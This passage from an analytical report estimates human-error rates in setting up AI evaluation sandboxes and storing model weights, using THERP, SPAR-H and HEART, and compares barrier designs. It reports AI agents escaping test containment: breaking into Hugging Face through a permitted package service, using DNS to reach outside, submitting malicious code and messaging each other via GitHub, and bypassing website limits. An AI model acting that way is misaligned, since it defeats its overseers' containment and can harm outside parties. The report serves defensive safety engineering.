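Kirwan's two percentages fit a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and on that curve only about 55% of estimates fall within a factor of five. The laboratory's annual estimate used an uncertainty factor of five for the HEP, which now looks too small. Changing it to ten widens the combined range from a factor of 16 to about 25 either way, so the expected number of harmful runs could be between 0.02 and 12 a year. Even that range may be too narrow, because the methods were built for industrial tasks, not network settings.

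### Predictions for reactor crews

The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) reports a larger test, using people whose performance nobody had yet measured. Fourteen licensed crews dealt with simulated accidents in a full-scale reactor simulator at Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions for 15 possible failures. The staff who analysed the crews' performance did not see the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before seeing the crews' results.

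Each accident had an easy version and a complicated one. The table shows five of the actions. The emergency cooling in the last three rows removes heat when the steam generators have lost their water supply.

| Action | Crews that failed | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate a leaking steam generator in time | 1 of 14 | Mostly consistent with the result |
| The same, with radiation readings missing | 7 of 14 | Many too low |
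| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | Mostly reasonable |
| The same, with two of three water-level readings wrong | 7 of 10 | Many too low |
| Start emergency cooling later, after missing the first chance | 0 of 7 | Many too high |

The teams disagreed widely, although the organisers had described the scenarios in detail and defined each failure strictly. In the leak scenarios, the predictions for a single action typically ranged over two orders of magnitude, even after the assessors set aside the highest and lowest. One team might therefore give an HEP of 0.001 where another gave 0.1. In the scenarios with no water supply, the range was slightly more than one order of magnitude.

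The two actions with missing or wrong readings most resemble an open sandbox, because the people involved lacked a clear sign that something was wrong. Some teams set these HEPs too low because they assumed that a crew following the right procedure would also understand the situation. Other teams recognised the difficulties but did not raise their HEPs to match. The laboratory's figure of 0.035 has a similar weakness, since it does not account for false beliefs.

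The last row concerns dependence, which most teams estimated with THERP's equations. At high dependence, at least half of the crews that missed the first chance should also miss the second, so the probability that seven such crews would all succeed is below 1%. But the extra time let the crews see that the water-level readings had gone flat, which made the instrument fault easier to recognise. The NRC concludes that analysts should pay more attention to new information of this kind and less to whether the same people are working in the same place. That supports giving reviewers the result of a connection test.

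No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low, so an analyst can't treat a SPAR-H result, for instance, as a cautious upper limit.

The study had too few crews to test small probabilities. When none of 14 crews fails, the HEP could plausibly be anything from 0.0001 to 0.13. The study could not have distinguished the laboratory's estimate of 0.035 for a sandbox from the 0.011 for an egress rule under ordinary conditions.

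Counting successes was also not straightforward. Three crews started emergency cooling in time despite the wrong readings, but two of them did so because their earlier actions had raised the reactor's pressure, which triggered a different instruction. A sandbox can pass an audit by similar luck, for example if an engineer leaves it open on a day when the wider network is down.

### Different analysts using the same method

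The Halden study could not show how far analysts using the same method agree, because nearly every method was used by only one team. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) had several teams apply each method to crews at an American plant's simulator. Teams using the same method reached different results, partly because they interpreted the working conditions differently. In a European exercise in the 1980s, 15 teams analysed routine testing and maintenance as well as an emergency, and their estimates also varied widely.

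For the egress rule, reasonable SPAR-H ratings of the same known facts gave HEPs from 0.04 to 0.59. Such inconsistency between analysts is one of two frequent criticisms that the NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) was written to address, the other being that different methods make different assumptions.

One remedy from the Halden study is to attach a written example to each rating. A laboratory could define procedures as "poor" if a specification is ambiguous about internet access, and "incomplete" if it doesn't mention access. Two analysts would then be more likely to choose the same multiplier, although it could still be wrong.

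### Multipliers taken from control rooms

Boring and Blackman trace many of SPAR-H's multipliers to specific situations in the THERP handbook. The table gives those most relevant to an egress rule.

| SPAR-H rating | Multiplier | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| High stress | 2 | Skilled plant staff doing step-by-step work under a heavy load |
| Moderate complexity | 2 | Operators responding to four alarms at once instead of three |
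| High complexity | 5 | Operators responding to six alarms at once |
| Misleading tools or displays | 50 | Controls that work against people's strong expectations |
| Poor work processes | 2 for judgement, 5 for action | A HEART condition, adjusted by expert judgement |

The laboratory rated its egress rule as moderately complex because the test environment had many components. Using the multiplier of 2 assumes that those components raise an engineer's chance of error as much as a fourth simultaneous alarm raises an operator's, which nobody has shown. Rating the complexity as normal would lower the HEP from 0.19 to 0.11, while rating it as high would raise it to 0.38.

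The multipliers for favourable conditions have even less support. THERP had no ready formula for crediting good conditions, so SPAR-H extrapolated the values by judgement and deliberately kept most of the benefits small.

The work also differs in that operators train for particular emergencies and work in crews, while an engineer may edit a text file alone, using a tool that changed last month. A multiplier may transfer better than a nominal HEP, because a heavy workload could double the error rate in both settings even if the starting rates differ. But that is an assumption, and Boring and Blackman say that SPAR-H does not guarantee valid HEPs. Concern that people might use such methods out of context was also one reason HRA tools were reviewed for HSE.

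### HEART and a year of security incidents

The test closest to AI containment comes from information security. *HEART-IS* (Evans, He and colleagues, 2018) adapted HEART and applied it to twelve months of reported incidents at a private company. With minor changes of wording, HEART's error-producing conditions described the causes well, but its calculated probabilities did not match the number of incidents caused by human error.

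*Evaluating information security core human error causes (IS-CHEC) technique in public sector* (Evans, He and colleagues, 2019) reports the same result for a year of incidents at a public healthcare organisation, where the categories fitted the incidents but the probabilities did not. IS-CHEC is the team's renamed and extended version of the technique.

Under-reporting could explain part of the mismatch. If staff send 100,000 confidential messages a year and misdirect 0.3% of them, they make 300 errors. If they notice and report only one in ten, the register will show 30. Some errors also never count as incidents because they do no harm.

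The choice of conditions may also distort the result. At the public organisation, the most common causes of error included too little time to detect and correct errors and no obvious way to reverse an action. HEART multiplies the human error probability by up to 11 for the first condition and up to 8 for the second. Applying both at full strength raises a probability of 0.003 to 0.26, which would imply a very large number of incidents in any routine task.

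Conditions that cause errors are also more common in incidents than in ordinary work. If a condition is present in 10% of tasks and multiplies the HEP by five, it will be present in about 36% of errors. An analyst who notices it in the incident reports and assumes it is present in every task will overestimate the average HEP by a factor of about 3.6. A laboratory that based its assumptions about working conditions on the 2026 incidents would risk the same bias, so it should also examine set-ups that went well.

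For 12 months, Evans's group then applied IS-CHEC to incidents as they occurred at two organisations that provide services to Britain's National Health Service. *Real-Time Information Security Incident Management* (Evans, He and colleagues, 2019) attributes an average of 79% of incidents at the public organisation and 89% at the private one to human error. These percentages are shares of incidents rather than HEPs.

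Reporting appears to have changed during the study. The public organisation recorded only four incidents in the first month, and Evans and colleagues did not believe this was the true number. Reports then generally rose until the tenth month, while the organisation was hiring security staff and running awareness campaigns, so the rise probably does not mean that the error rate worsened. Reports at the private organisation, which had a more established system, generally fell.

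Evans and colleagues also report correlations of about 0.98 between the number of all incidents and the number caused by human error. This adds little, because human error caused most of the incidents. The causes are more informative. The most common cause at both organisations was a lack of checks on people's work, which accounted for 56% of recorded incidents at the public organisation and 33% at the private one. Yet both often responded with training or awareness sessions, which rank as less effective under the technique because they rely on people's memory.

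### Is human error the right thing to count?

Some safety researchers object to estimating error probabilities at all. The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel argues that people usually call an action an error only after it has turned out badly. For example, an engineer who reuses last week's configuration file saves time and normally gets a working sandbox, but if the old file permits internet access, the same habit is called an error. On this view, success and failure come from the same ordinary adjustments to work, so errors are not a separate class of actions with a fixed probability.

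Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, adds that people generally do what makes sense to them given their knowledge, goals and pressures. If an Irregular engineer believed that a test was meant to have internet access, opening the connection was the right way to act on that belief. It was an error only under an agreement that the two companies may have understood differently. Calling the engineer the cause could end the investigation before anyone examines the agreement.

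HRA practitioners can reply that they define the failure before the work begins and do not need to blame anyone. At Halden, the organisers defined each failure in terms of the task and usually set a time limit. A laboratory can also decide in advance that a set-up has failed if a sandbox listed as closed can reach a public address. If the list is right, this answers much of the objection to an audit. It answers less of the objection to shares such as 79% and 89%, because investigators chose the causes after the incidents.

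Counting staff errors also need not lead to blaming staff. After using IS-CHEC, a security manager at the public organisation said that the person who makes an error has "probably actually been a victim of whatever the cause is". Evans and colleagues cite the view that such errors result from wider organisational failings.

Hollnagel's emphasis on context has influenced HRA too. In some newer methods, analysts describe how a particular situation could lead a crew to fail, instead of starting from a list of multipliers. At Halden these descriptions often matched what crews did, but the resulting HEPs were not necessarily more accurate. A laboratory may therefore learn more from the description than from the HEP.

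Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes a different objection. She argues that accidents can happen when every component works as designed, because the components interact in unsafe ways. In the OpenAI and AISI cases, for example, staff had deliberately allowed the connections. Her alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is a method for identifying unsafe actions and interactions without assigning probabilities to them.

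The usual reply is that HRA is only one part of a risk assessment. A laboratory could use STPA to find possible routes out, then use HRA for the routes that stay closed only if somebody carries out a task correctly. This is sensible, but the laboratory's annual figure would still leave out accidents in which nobody gets a task wrong. The Hugging Face attack and AISI's tests show that such accidents are not negligible.

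The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex, and have so little slack, that small failures will sooner or later combine in ways nobody foresaw. Extra safeguards can make this worse by adding interactions. The January case involving Claude Opus 4.6 fits his point about small failures combining, because the disabled target, the task the model could not abandon and the open connection would each probably have done little harm alone.

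Multiplying the probabilities of separate faults can badly underestimate how often they occur together. If each of three faults affected 1% of environments independently, all three would occur together in one environment in a million. If one hurried team caused them, and the second and third faults each had a 30% chance of occurring once the earlier ones were present, all three would occur together in 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0009 of environments, or 900 times as many.

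HRA analysts can include dependence of this kind, but only for combinations they have thought of. Perrow's objection is therefore a good reason to treat the estimate as incomplete, and to prefer removing a connection over adding another check on it. His argument about slack applies less to AI tests than to reactors. Anthropic could stop all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found suspicious transcripts, whereas a reactor still produces heat after operators shut it down.

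### Uses that need less accuracy

Analysts can rank tasks correctly even when all their HEP estimates are wrong. The next table estimates how often they would correctly identify which of two tasks has the higher HEP, using the bell curve from Kirwan's results and assuming that the errors in the two HEP estimates are independent.

| Real difference between the two HEPs | Correct order from one estimate of each | Correct order from the average of four estimates of each |
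|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 64% | 77% |
| 10 times | 78% | 94% |
| 100 times | 94% | Over 99% |

The averages are taken on a logarithmic scale. Averaging helps less if the analysts share a false belief. An analyst who overestimates every HEP by a similar amount might rank tasks better than the table suggests.

The Halden results are another reason for caution, because many individual teams ranked the actions wrongly, and some gave HEPs less than ten times apart to actions of very different difficulty. The teams' combined predictions were better, and ranked the four hardest actions in the leak scenarios correctly. A laboratory can reasonably use several analysts to identify its most error-prone jobs, but it shouldn't prioritize one job over another because their estimated HEPs differ by a factor of three.

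Comparing two designs for the same job is more reliable than relying on a single estimate, because much of the inaccuracy affects both designs. The THERP estimate for a sandbox set-up was 0.035 with a tick-off list and 0.11 without one, a ratio of about 3.2. If every step's real HEP were five times higher, the totals would be 0.17 and 0.46, but the ratio would fall only to about 2.8. This advantage disappears if an analyst uses THERP for one design and SPAR-H for the other, or if the new design introduces a kind of error that the old one lacked.

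The estimate of about one open environment a year is a good enough reason to start testing finished sandboxes, but it can't show a board or a regulator that the laboratory will have only one. Tests on a few dozen people also can't support a human error probability (HEP) of 0.00001.

A laboratory can still make a sound decision with an inaccurate HEP if the decision stays the same across the plausible range. For a sandbox set-up, it should assess the design at 0.0035 and 0.35 as well as 0.035. If the design is acceptable at all three values, a more precise estimate would change little. If it is acceptable only at the lowest, the laboratory needs either its own data or a different design.

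## Which network and sandbox designs tolerate realistic error rates?

The imaginary laboratory relies on one barrier, the network setting of each sandbox, so a single error that review misses can open a route. At a rate of 0.002 such errors per set-up, 500 set-ups a year produce about one open environment. In a more tolerant design, a route opens only if at least two things go wrong.

This comparison counts every open environment, whether or not a model uses it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends building controls on the assumption that AI agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. A laboratory that follows this advice should not assume that a model is unlikely to use an open environment.

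### Two barriers and a shared cause

Suppose the laboratory adds a firewall that blocks internet traffic whatever the sandbox's own setting. If staff set up the firewall separately for each environment, get it wrong equally often, and the two failures are independent, the result is:

500 × 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.002 open environments a year

That is one every 500 years, which is too good to believe because a single mistake can defeat both barriers, a problem known as common-cause failure. An engineer who wrongly thinks an exercise needs the internet will open the sandbox and then ask for an opening in the firewall too.

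Reliability engineers often estimate such failures with the beta-factor model, which the American engineer Karl Fleming introduced for nuclear plants in 1975. Beta (β) is the share of a barrier's failures whose cause also defeats the other barrier. If each barrier fails with probability p:

chance that both fail = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

The term β × p covers shared causes, and the squared term covers separate failures that coincide. With β at 0.1 and p at 0.002, the chance is 0.0002 + 0.000003, or about 0.0002. Over 500 set-ups, that gives 0.1 open environments a year, or one every ten years. Shared causes account for 98% of them.

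| β | Open environments per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 |

Unless β is very small, the result is roughly β times the figure for a single barrier. Adding a third barrier would barely help, because the model assumes that a shared cause defeats every barrier. With β at 0.1, it would lower the total only from 0.102 to 0.100. The model somewhat understates the benefit of a third barrier, since some real causes would defeat two barriers but not the third. Even so, the laboratory would usually gain more by making its two barriers less alike.

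Analysts often start with a β of about 0.1 for equipment such as pumps and valves. There is no established value for network barriers, and β could well be higher when the same people configure both barriers. A laboratory could count how many failures of one barrier also opened the other, but with about one failure a year, it would need decades to get a useful figure. It can learn more quickly by listing what the barriers share, such as an engineer, a specification, a template or an administrator's account.

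A shared reviewer matters much less than a shared specification, because a wrong specification causes the errors in both barriers as well as hiding them. Before review, each barrier is open in 0.0035 of set-ups, and the reviewer misses 55% of those. If engineers make their errors independently but one reviewer always misses both or neither, the laboratory should expect 500 × 0.0035² × 0.55 = 0.003 open environments a year, compared with 0.002 for two independent reviewers.

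The misunderstanding with Irregular defeated two safeguards in this way, because it left the network open and also made Anthropic's prompt false.

### Closed defaults, templates and separate owners

If a network denies all traffic except to hosts on a list (an allowlist), an engineer who forgets a step usually leaves the sandbox closed, because a route opens only when somebody adds something wrong. A closed default therefore lowers the third term of the chain, the share of errors that open a route. The laboratory already assumes a partly closed default and a share of 0.1. If its platform instead stayed open until staff closed it, and the share were 0.4, the total would be about four open environments a year. If stricter defaults cut the share to 0.02, the total would be about 0.2 a year.

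The default has to come with the tool, because people often leave defaults alone. NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) lists default configurations and too little separation between parts of a network among the problems the agency's security teams keep finding. Staff can also defeat an allowlist by permitting everything, as the owners of most firewalls in Wool's audit had done, but the platform can refuse entries that broad.

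Asking a person to approve each exception is a weaker safeguard. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding tool approved about 93% of permission prompts, and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew. The figure doesn't measure how many of those requests should have been refused, but it is a reason not to count routine approval as a full barrier.

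Building every environment from one tested template mainly lowers the human error probability (HEP). If the template fixes nine of the 12 steps and leaves three to the engineer, the HEP falls from 0.035 to 1 − (1 − 0.003)³ = 0.009, and errors in those three steps leave about 0.25 environments open a year.

The template can be wrong too. If staff release ten versions a year, use each for 50 set-ups, and are as likely to leave a version open as a hand-built environment, the templates add:

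10 × 0.002 × 50 = 1 open environment a year

The total would then be 1.25, slightly worse than before. The open environments would also occur in batches of 50, about once every 50 years. The benefit of a template comes from testing it. An engineer can spend a day examining each of ten versions, which nobody could do for 500 sandboxes. If this testing made an open version 20 times less likely, the total would fall to about 0.3.

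Assigning the barriers to different teams lowers β. If one engineer sets both from the same file, β might be 0.5. If a network security team controls the firewall, β might be 0.1, which would cut the expected number of open environments from 0.5 to 0.1 a year. But the network team needs its own source of information, such as the customer. If it opens the firewall whenever a test's author files a request, a false belief held by the author will make both barriers fail. Using two different firewall products protects against a flaw in one, but not against a wrong specification.

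A second barrier can also fail without anyone noticing, because the sandbox stays closed as long as the other barrier works. If the firewall was open for a tenth of the year, the laboratory should expect about 0.1 open environments from that period alone. Staff therefore need to test each barrier with the other one open and no model in the sandbox.

### A connection test that stops the run

Before the model starts, a small program inside the sandbox can try to reach the outside world. If it connects, the platform cancels the run. This lowers the fourth term, the chance that checks miss the error. If the test misses 5% of open routes:

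0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048 open environments a year

The laboratory would go from one open environment a year to about one every 20 years. A second barrier would need a β of about 0.05 to match that, and the test is probably cheaper.

One way the test can fail is that its misses may not be random. A 5% miss rate could mean that one kind of fault, such as an open name lookup, gets through every time. Green (2026) reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model in September after an agent used DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, to access a remote chatbot.

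The program might also run in a different container from the model, or finish before the platform attaches the last network. Repeating the test during the run would catch later changes. The connection might also fail only because the outside server is down. The laboratory can rule this out by connecting to its own server and confirming from elsewhere that the server is working.

Crashes and exceptions can do more damage than gaps in the test itself:

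| Condition | Open routes missed | One open environment every |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs every time | 5% | 21 years |
| Test crashes 2% of the time and the platform records a pass | 7% | 15 years |
| Staff skip the test for 10% of environments | 14.5% | 7 years |

The platform should start a run only after a test confirms that the connection failed. Staff will still be tempted to override the test when it blocks urgent work, and a contractor's environment may never have included it.

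### Expiry and physical separation

Automatic expiry removes an environment, a permission or a password after a set time unless somebody renews it. Routes open as often as before but close sooner, which lowers the fifth term, the chance of use. At one harmful run in 10,000, an open environment that expires after 500 runs has a 5% chance of producing one, compared with 39% for one that expires after 5,000.

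That gain disappears if people have to rebuild everything by hand. The laboratory would need ten times as many environments to do the same work, and staff setting up 5,000 a year would leave about 9.6 open. Models would do harm in 0.47 environments a year, more than the original 0.38. A program that rebuilt the sandbox from the same faulty file would reopen the route.

Expiry is better suited to exceptions. If permission to reach an outside host lapses after 48 hours, nobody has to remember to delete it before the next test. The US agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends testing the emergency shutdown before anyone needs it and using short-lived credentials. These credentials help even if the network is open, because a password that a model finds may no longer work.

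A network with no cable, wireless link or gateway to the outside removes most of the opportunities for error, the first term. An engineer can't open a route out by editing a sandbox's file, so the 500 set-ups no longer count. Only work on the network itself could open one. With five such changes a year at the same error rate of 0.002, the laboratory should expect 0.01 open networks a year, although each would expose every sandbox inside.

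Complete separation is inconvenient. The model normally runs elsewhere, so the laboratory would have to move the weights into the closed network, which creates a different risk. Staff would also have to carry software in on storage devices. A cloud network with no internet gateway is a reasonable compromise if it connects only to the model's API, the interface through which programs call the model. The engineer who sets up a sandbox should have no permission to create a gateway, so that only someone else could open one by mistake. Staff must also switch off any web search that the model's provider offers through the API, because it would give the model internet access even if the sandbox passed every connection test.

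### The designs at three error rates

Since the HEP of 0.035 could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, a tolerant design also has to work at 0.0035 and 0.35. The table gives the expected number of open environments in a year of 500 set-ups. It assumes one dependent reviewer throughout, a β of 0.1 and a connection test that misses 5%.

| Design | HEP 0.0035 | HEP 0.035 | HEP 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
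| One barrier, open unless staff close it | 0.4 | 4 | 39 |
| One barrier, mostly closed by default | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Two barriers | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| One barrier and a connection test | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Two barriers and a connection test | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.06 |

Suppose the laboratory will accept at most one open environment every five years, or 0.2 a year. Its present design meets that limit only if the HEP is near the bottom of the range. Adding either a second barrier or a connection test meets it at the central estimate, but only adding both meets it at all three estimates.

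The bottom right figure is the least reliable. If a third of set-ups contained an error, the staff would probably be rushed or badly informed, and they might also skip the test. If the test missed 20% of errors, the figure would rise from 0.06 to about 0.2, which is at the limit.

### Should tests have internet access?

Every design above is for a sandbox that is meant to be closed. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test, because real attackers use the internet. A model that can't look up a technique or download a tool may appear less dangerous than it is, and the laboratory may then release it with safeguards that are too weak. But Irregular's post doesn't compare scores with and without access, so an outsider can't tell how much realism a sealed test loses.

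Many useful tests already run without internet access, including, Anthropic reports, most of its cybersecurity benchmarks. Access can also make a high score poor evidence of skill, because the model may have found the answers online. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so, according to Green, because they reasoned that the answers to their benchmark might be there.

Allowing some exercises online also weakens the barriers around the others. If one exercise in ten has approved access, an open connection no longer looks wrong to a reviewer, and the connection test needs a list of exceptions that somebody must keep correct. An engineer can hardly misunderstand whether a given exercise should be sealed if the laboratory seals all of them.

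Filtered access is the usual compromise. The US agencies recommend a strict allowlist where possible and a monitored gateway for any necessary traffic. The model could then download tools from a few named hosts and reach nothing else.

Agents can still harm people through an approved host. In AISI's tests, agents used GitHub to submit malicious code and leave messages for one another, and GitHub would likely be on any list of approved sites for downloading tools. Allowing only downloads, or providing a local copy of the tools, would have prevented those actions. The gateway also needs protection, since the package service that OpenAI's agents exploited was, as Green notes, their only permitted way out.

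Longer lists of egress rules give staff more chances to make mistakes, a risk that a sealed test avoids because it has no list. At SPAR-H's error probability of 0.011 per egress rule under ordinary conditions, a list of ten hosts has about a 10% chance of containing at least one wrong entry.

For most purposes, sealed tests with local copies of software and websites seem the better default. But the copies contain only what staff expected the model to need, so a model that would have found something unexpected will score too low. Where that matters, a laboratory could add a few runs with filtered access and close supervision. The supervisors would need to be able to block an action before it takes effect. In AISI's tests, 10 of 122 runs went out of bounds. At that rate, there is about an 82% chance that at least one of 20 independent runs with open access would do so.

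Organizations that run AI evaluations are moving toward tighter limits on internet access. Anthropic's rules for outside testers make sealed environments the default. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, the company and the tester must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, after Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. Irregular has promised a white paper on the subject but had given no publication date as of August, according to The Record.

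### What laboratories and testers changed

The next table lists the main changes that Anthropic, Irregular and OpenAI announced in August 2026 and the part of the estimate that each change seems most likely to affect.

| Organisation | Change | Part of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sandboxes for cyber tests may connect only to the model's API by default | Share of errors that open a route |
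| Anthropic | Somebody verifies the configuration before every evaluation | Chance that checks miss the error |
| Anthropic | A live monitor blocks unexpected internet access | Chance of use |
| Anthropic | Prompts state the limits as instructions | Chance of use |
| Anthropic | Controls, still in development, to stop staff accidentally running agents with weaker protections | HEP |
| Anthropic | Security staff retired shared internal services, mostly before July | β |
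| Irregular | Clearer documents record each exercise's set-up and assumptions | HEP |
| Irregular | Staff recheck each exercise before it runs | Chance that checks miss the error |
| Irregular | People review more of what models do | Time that a route stays open |
| Irregular | An internal team challenges assumptions about containment | Dependence between checks |
| OpenAI | A review of how it approves internet access and sets rules for isolation, monitoring and stopping | None until it produces new rules |

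Anthropic's closed default and its verification step should do the most to prevent open environments. The benefit of verification depends on who or what does it, and the published practices do not specify this. At the imaginary laboratory, about 0.5 open environments a year would remain if a colleague reread the file and relied heavily on the engineer's judgement, compared with about 0.05 if a program tried the connection.

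Changing the prompt takes almost no effort. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. If staff leave the connection open by mistake, the model has then been given an instruction that still applies instead of a false statement.

Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and has its models search for weaknesses in the underlying software. That work addresses unknown flaws of the kind OpenAI's agents exploited, so it should not change any term in the chain.

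A live monitor should get less credit than a closed network, because it acts only after a model has found a route out. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models during tests. The US agencies caution against relying on AI alone for this. If the same false explanation misleads both the monitor and the model it watches, β between them could be high.

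OpenAI said in August that it would examine how it assesses requests for internet access and agrees on the scope of a test. Those are the right subjects, and a clear agreement on scope would address the misunderstanding behind the Anthropic cases. But an analyst can't lower an HEP just because a review is planned. AISI has gone further in carrying out its commitments. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and redesigned its evaluations, and that it resumed most of its testing around the end of September. Those changes mainly limit access that AISI used to grant on purpose, and the chain doesn't count that kind of access.

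Irregular's recheck before each run would lower the fourth term if it covers the network. Its post describes the recheck mainly as a way to find fictional names that match new websites, and finding those names would affect only what a model does once a route is open. The extra manual review may also be hard to sustain. At ten minutes per simulation, one person would need 167 hours to review 1,000 simulations, and Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours for the whole evaluation.

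Alan Woodward, the computer scientist who criticised Irregular's account of the incidents, also objected that its post gives no dates for the fixes, no names of people responsible and no criteria for outsiders to verify them. A laboratory that uses Irregular's environments should therefore keep its old estimates until it has run its own connection tests there.

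## Which arrangements for model weights tolerate mistakes?

Closing an exposed folder of model weights helps only if staff find the error and fix it before somebody finishes the first download. Anyone with a complete copy can run the model without the laboratory's safeguards or monitoring and can share the copy, which the laboratory can't recall. By contrast, when staff close an open sandbox, every later run is contained again.

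In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral as evidence of at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and possibly a second. Meta had shared its model with outside researchers and Mistral had shared its model with a customer, so neither leak began with a storage error. Neither company could get the files back.

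Suppose an outsider has a 1% chance each day of finding and copying an exposed file. If staff close the exposure after one day, the chance that somebody has a copy is 1%. After 30 days it is 26%, and after three years it is almost 100%.

An engineer could expose weights this way by making a storage location public, creating an access token (a key or link that opens stored files) with too wide a scope, uploading the files to the wrong repository, or leaving a copy on a test machine. These mistakes are usually latent errors, because everyone who needs the weights can still use them. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, reports that laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, though this is becoming less common.

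### Accidental exposures at AI companies

Microsoft's AI researchers made the token mistake while sharing open-source material on GitHub, where they gave users a link for downloading AI models from the company's cloud storage. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that such a link can be limited to specific files. But Bloomberg's *Microsoft AI Researchers Accidentally Exposed Big Cache of Data* (2023) reports that this one opened the entire storage account. The link exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

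The OECD's *Microsoft AI Researchers Leak 38TB of Sensitive Data via Misconfigured Azure Storage* (2023) says the exposure had gone undetected since 2020. Fortune (2023) reported that Wiz, a cloud security company, found it on 22 June 2023 and alerted Microsoft. It may have lasted so long partly because the storage account looked completely private on inspection. CRN's *Microsoft AI Research Team ‘Accidentally’ Exposes 38 Terabytes Of Private Data* notes that the token was also valid until 2051.

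Outsiders could download weights through the link, but Microsoft had meant to publish those models. The published descriptions of the private data mention no unreleased weights. Microsoft told The Record that the incident exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. According to the OECD's entry, an outsider could also have inserted malicious code into the models.

Anthropic's accident in March 2026 was more like uploading a file to the wrong place. When the company published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its coding tool, the package included a file that let anyone reconstruct the original source code. Fortune (2026) reports that this exposed about 500,000 lines of code but no model weights. Days earlier, Anthropic had accidentally exposed a draft blog post about a forthcoming model.

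Anthropic called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". That distinction would matter little for weights, because a stranger can run a published copy as easily as a stolen one. Anthropic promptly withdrew the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies of the code on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*. A terabyte of weights would spread more slowly than a small package, but withdrawing the weights would be just as ineffective once a few people had them.

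Unauthorised use of a model is easier to stop, as another Anthropic case shows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to the company's API. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors had been able to send requests to the model but not to copy it, so they could no longer use it once they lost access.

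### Safeguards for each kind of mistake

The table shows how three common safeguards apply to the four mistakes.

| Mistake | Two-person authorisation | Encryption with a separate key | Limit on outbound data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public storage setting | Helps if it covers storage settings | Helps | No help if the storage provider serves the file |
| Token with too wide a scope | Helps if it covers new tokens | Helps unless the token also opens the key | No help if the storage provider serves the file |
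| Upload to the wrong repository | Helps if uploads need approval | Helps if the file is still encrypted | Slows the upload |
| Copy left on a test machine | Little help, because nobody has to ask for approval | Helps if the machine no longer holds the key | Slows later copying if the machine is behind the limit |

Two-person authorisation works best when software enforces it. For example, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing a cryptographic secret between two people so that neither can act alone. This prevents an engineer from skipping the second person, but it doesn't make that person's judgement independent. Someone who approves "copy the model to the test cluster" may not know that half the company can read the destination folder. The approval screen should therefore list who will be able to read the new copy.

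Keeping fewer copies gives staff fewer places to make a mistake. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure each year, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 4% with 40 copies and about 0.4% with four. RAND recommends storing weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, where researchers can't freely copy them. Some of its experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

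Encryption makes a misplaced file useless to anyone without the key. But many storage services encrypt files on their disks and decrypt them automatically for any request they accept. If an engineer makes such a folder public, strangers may be able to download a readable copy. The laboratory therefore needs to encrypt the weights before storing them and keep the key in a separate system, under a different administrator. Backups can undo this separation. Microsoft's exposed backups contained private keys and passwords. A backup that held both the weights and their key would create a shared failure, because one leak would expose both.

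Specialised hardware can go further by using the weights without releasing them. In confidential computing, a protected part of the chip decrypts the weights, runs approved code and outputs only the model's answers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this approach, although it was not ready for production use in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and commercial designs aren't meant to stop physical attacks.

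Those gaps matter less for staff mistakes than for espionage, because mistakes such as sharing the wrong folder don't involve tampering with a chip. But staff can still approve the wrong code. RAND notes that popular debugging and research software often needs full access to the weights. If a reviewer approved a tool that saved an unencrypted copy to disk, the weights would again be vulnerable to ordinary storage errors.

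### How much time an outbound limit buys

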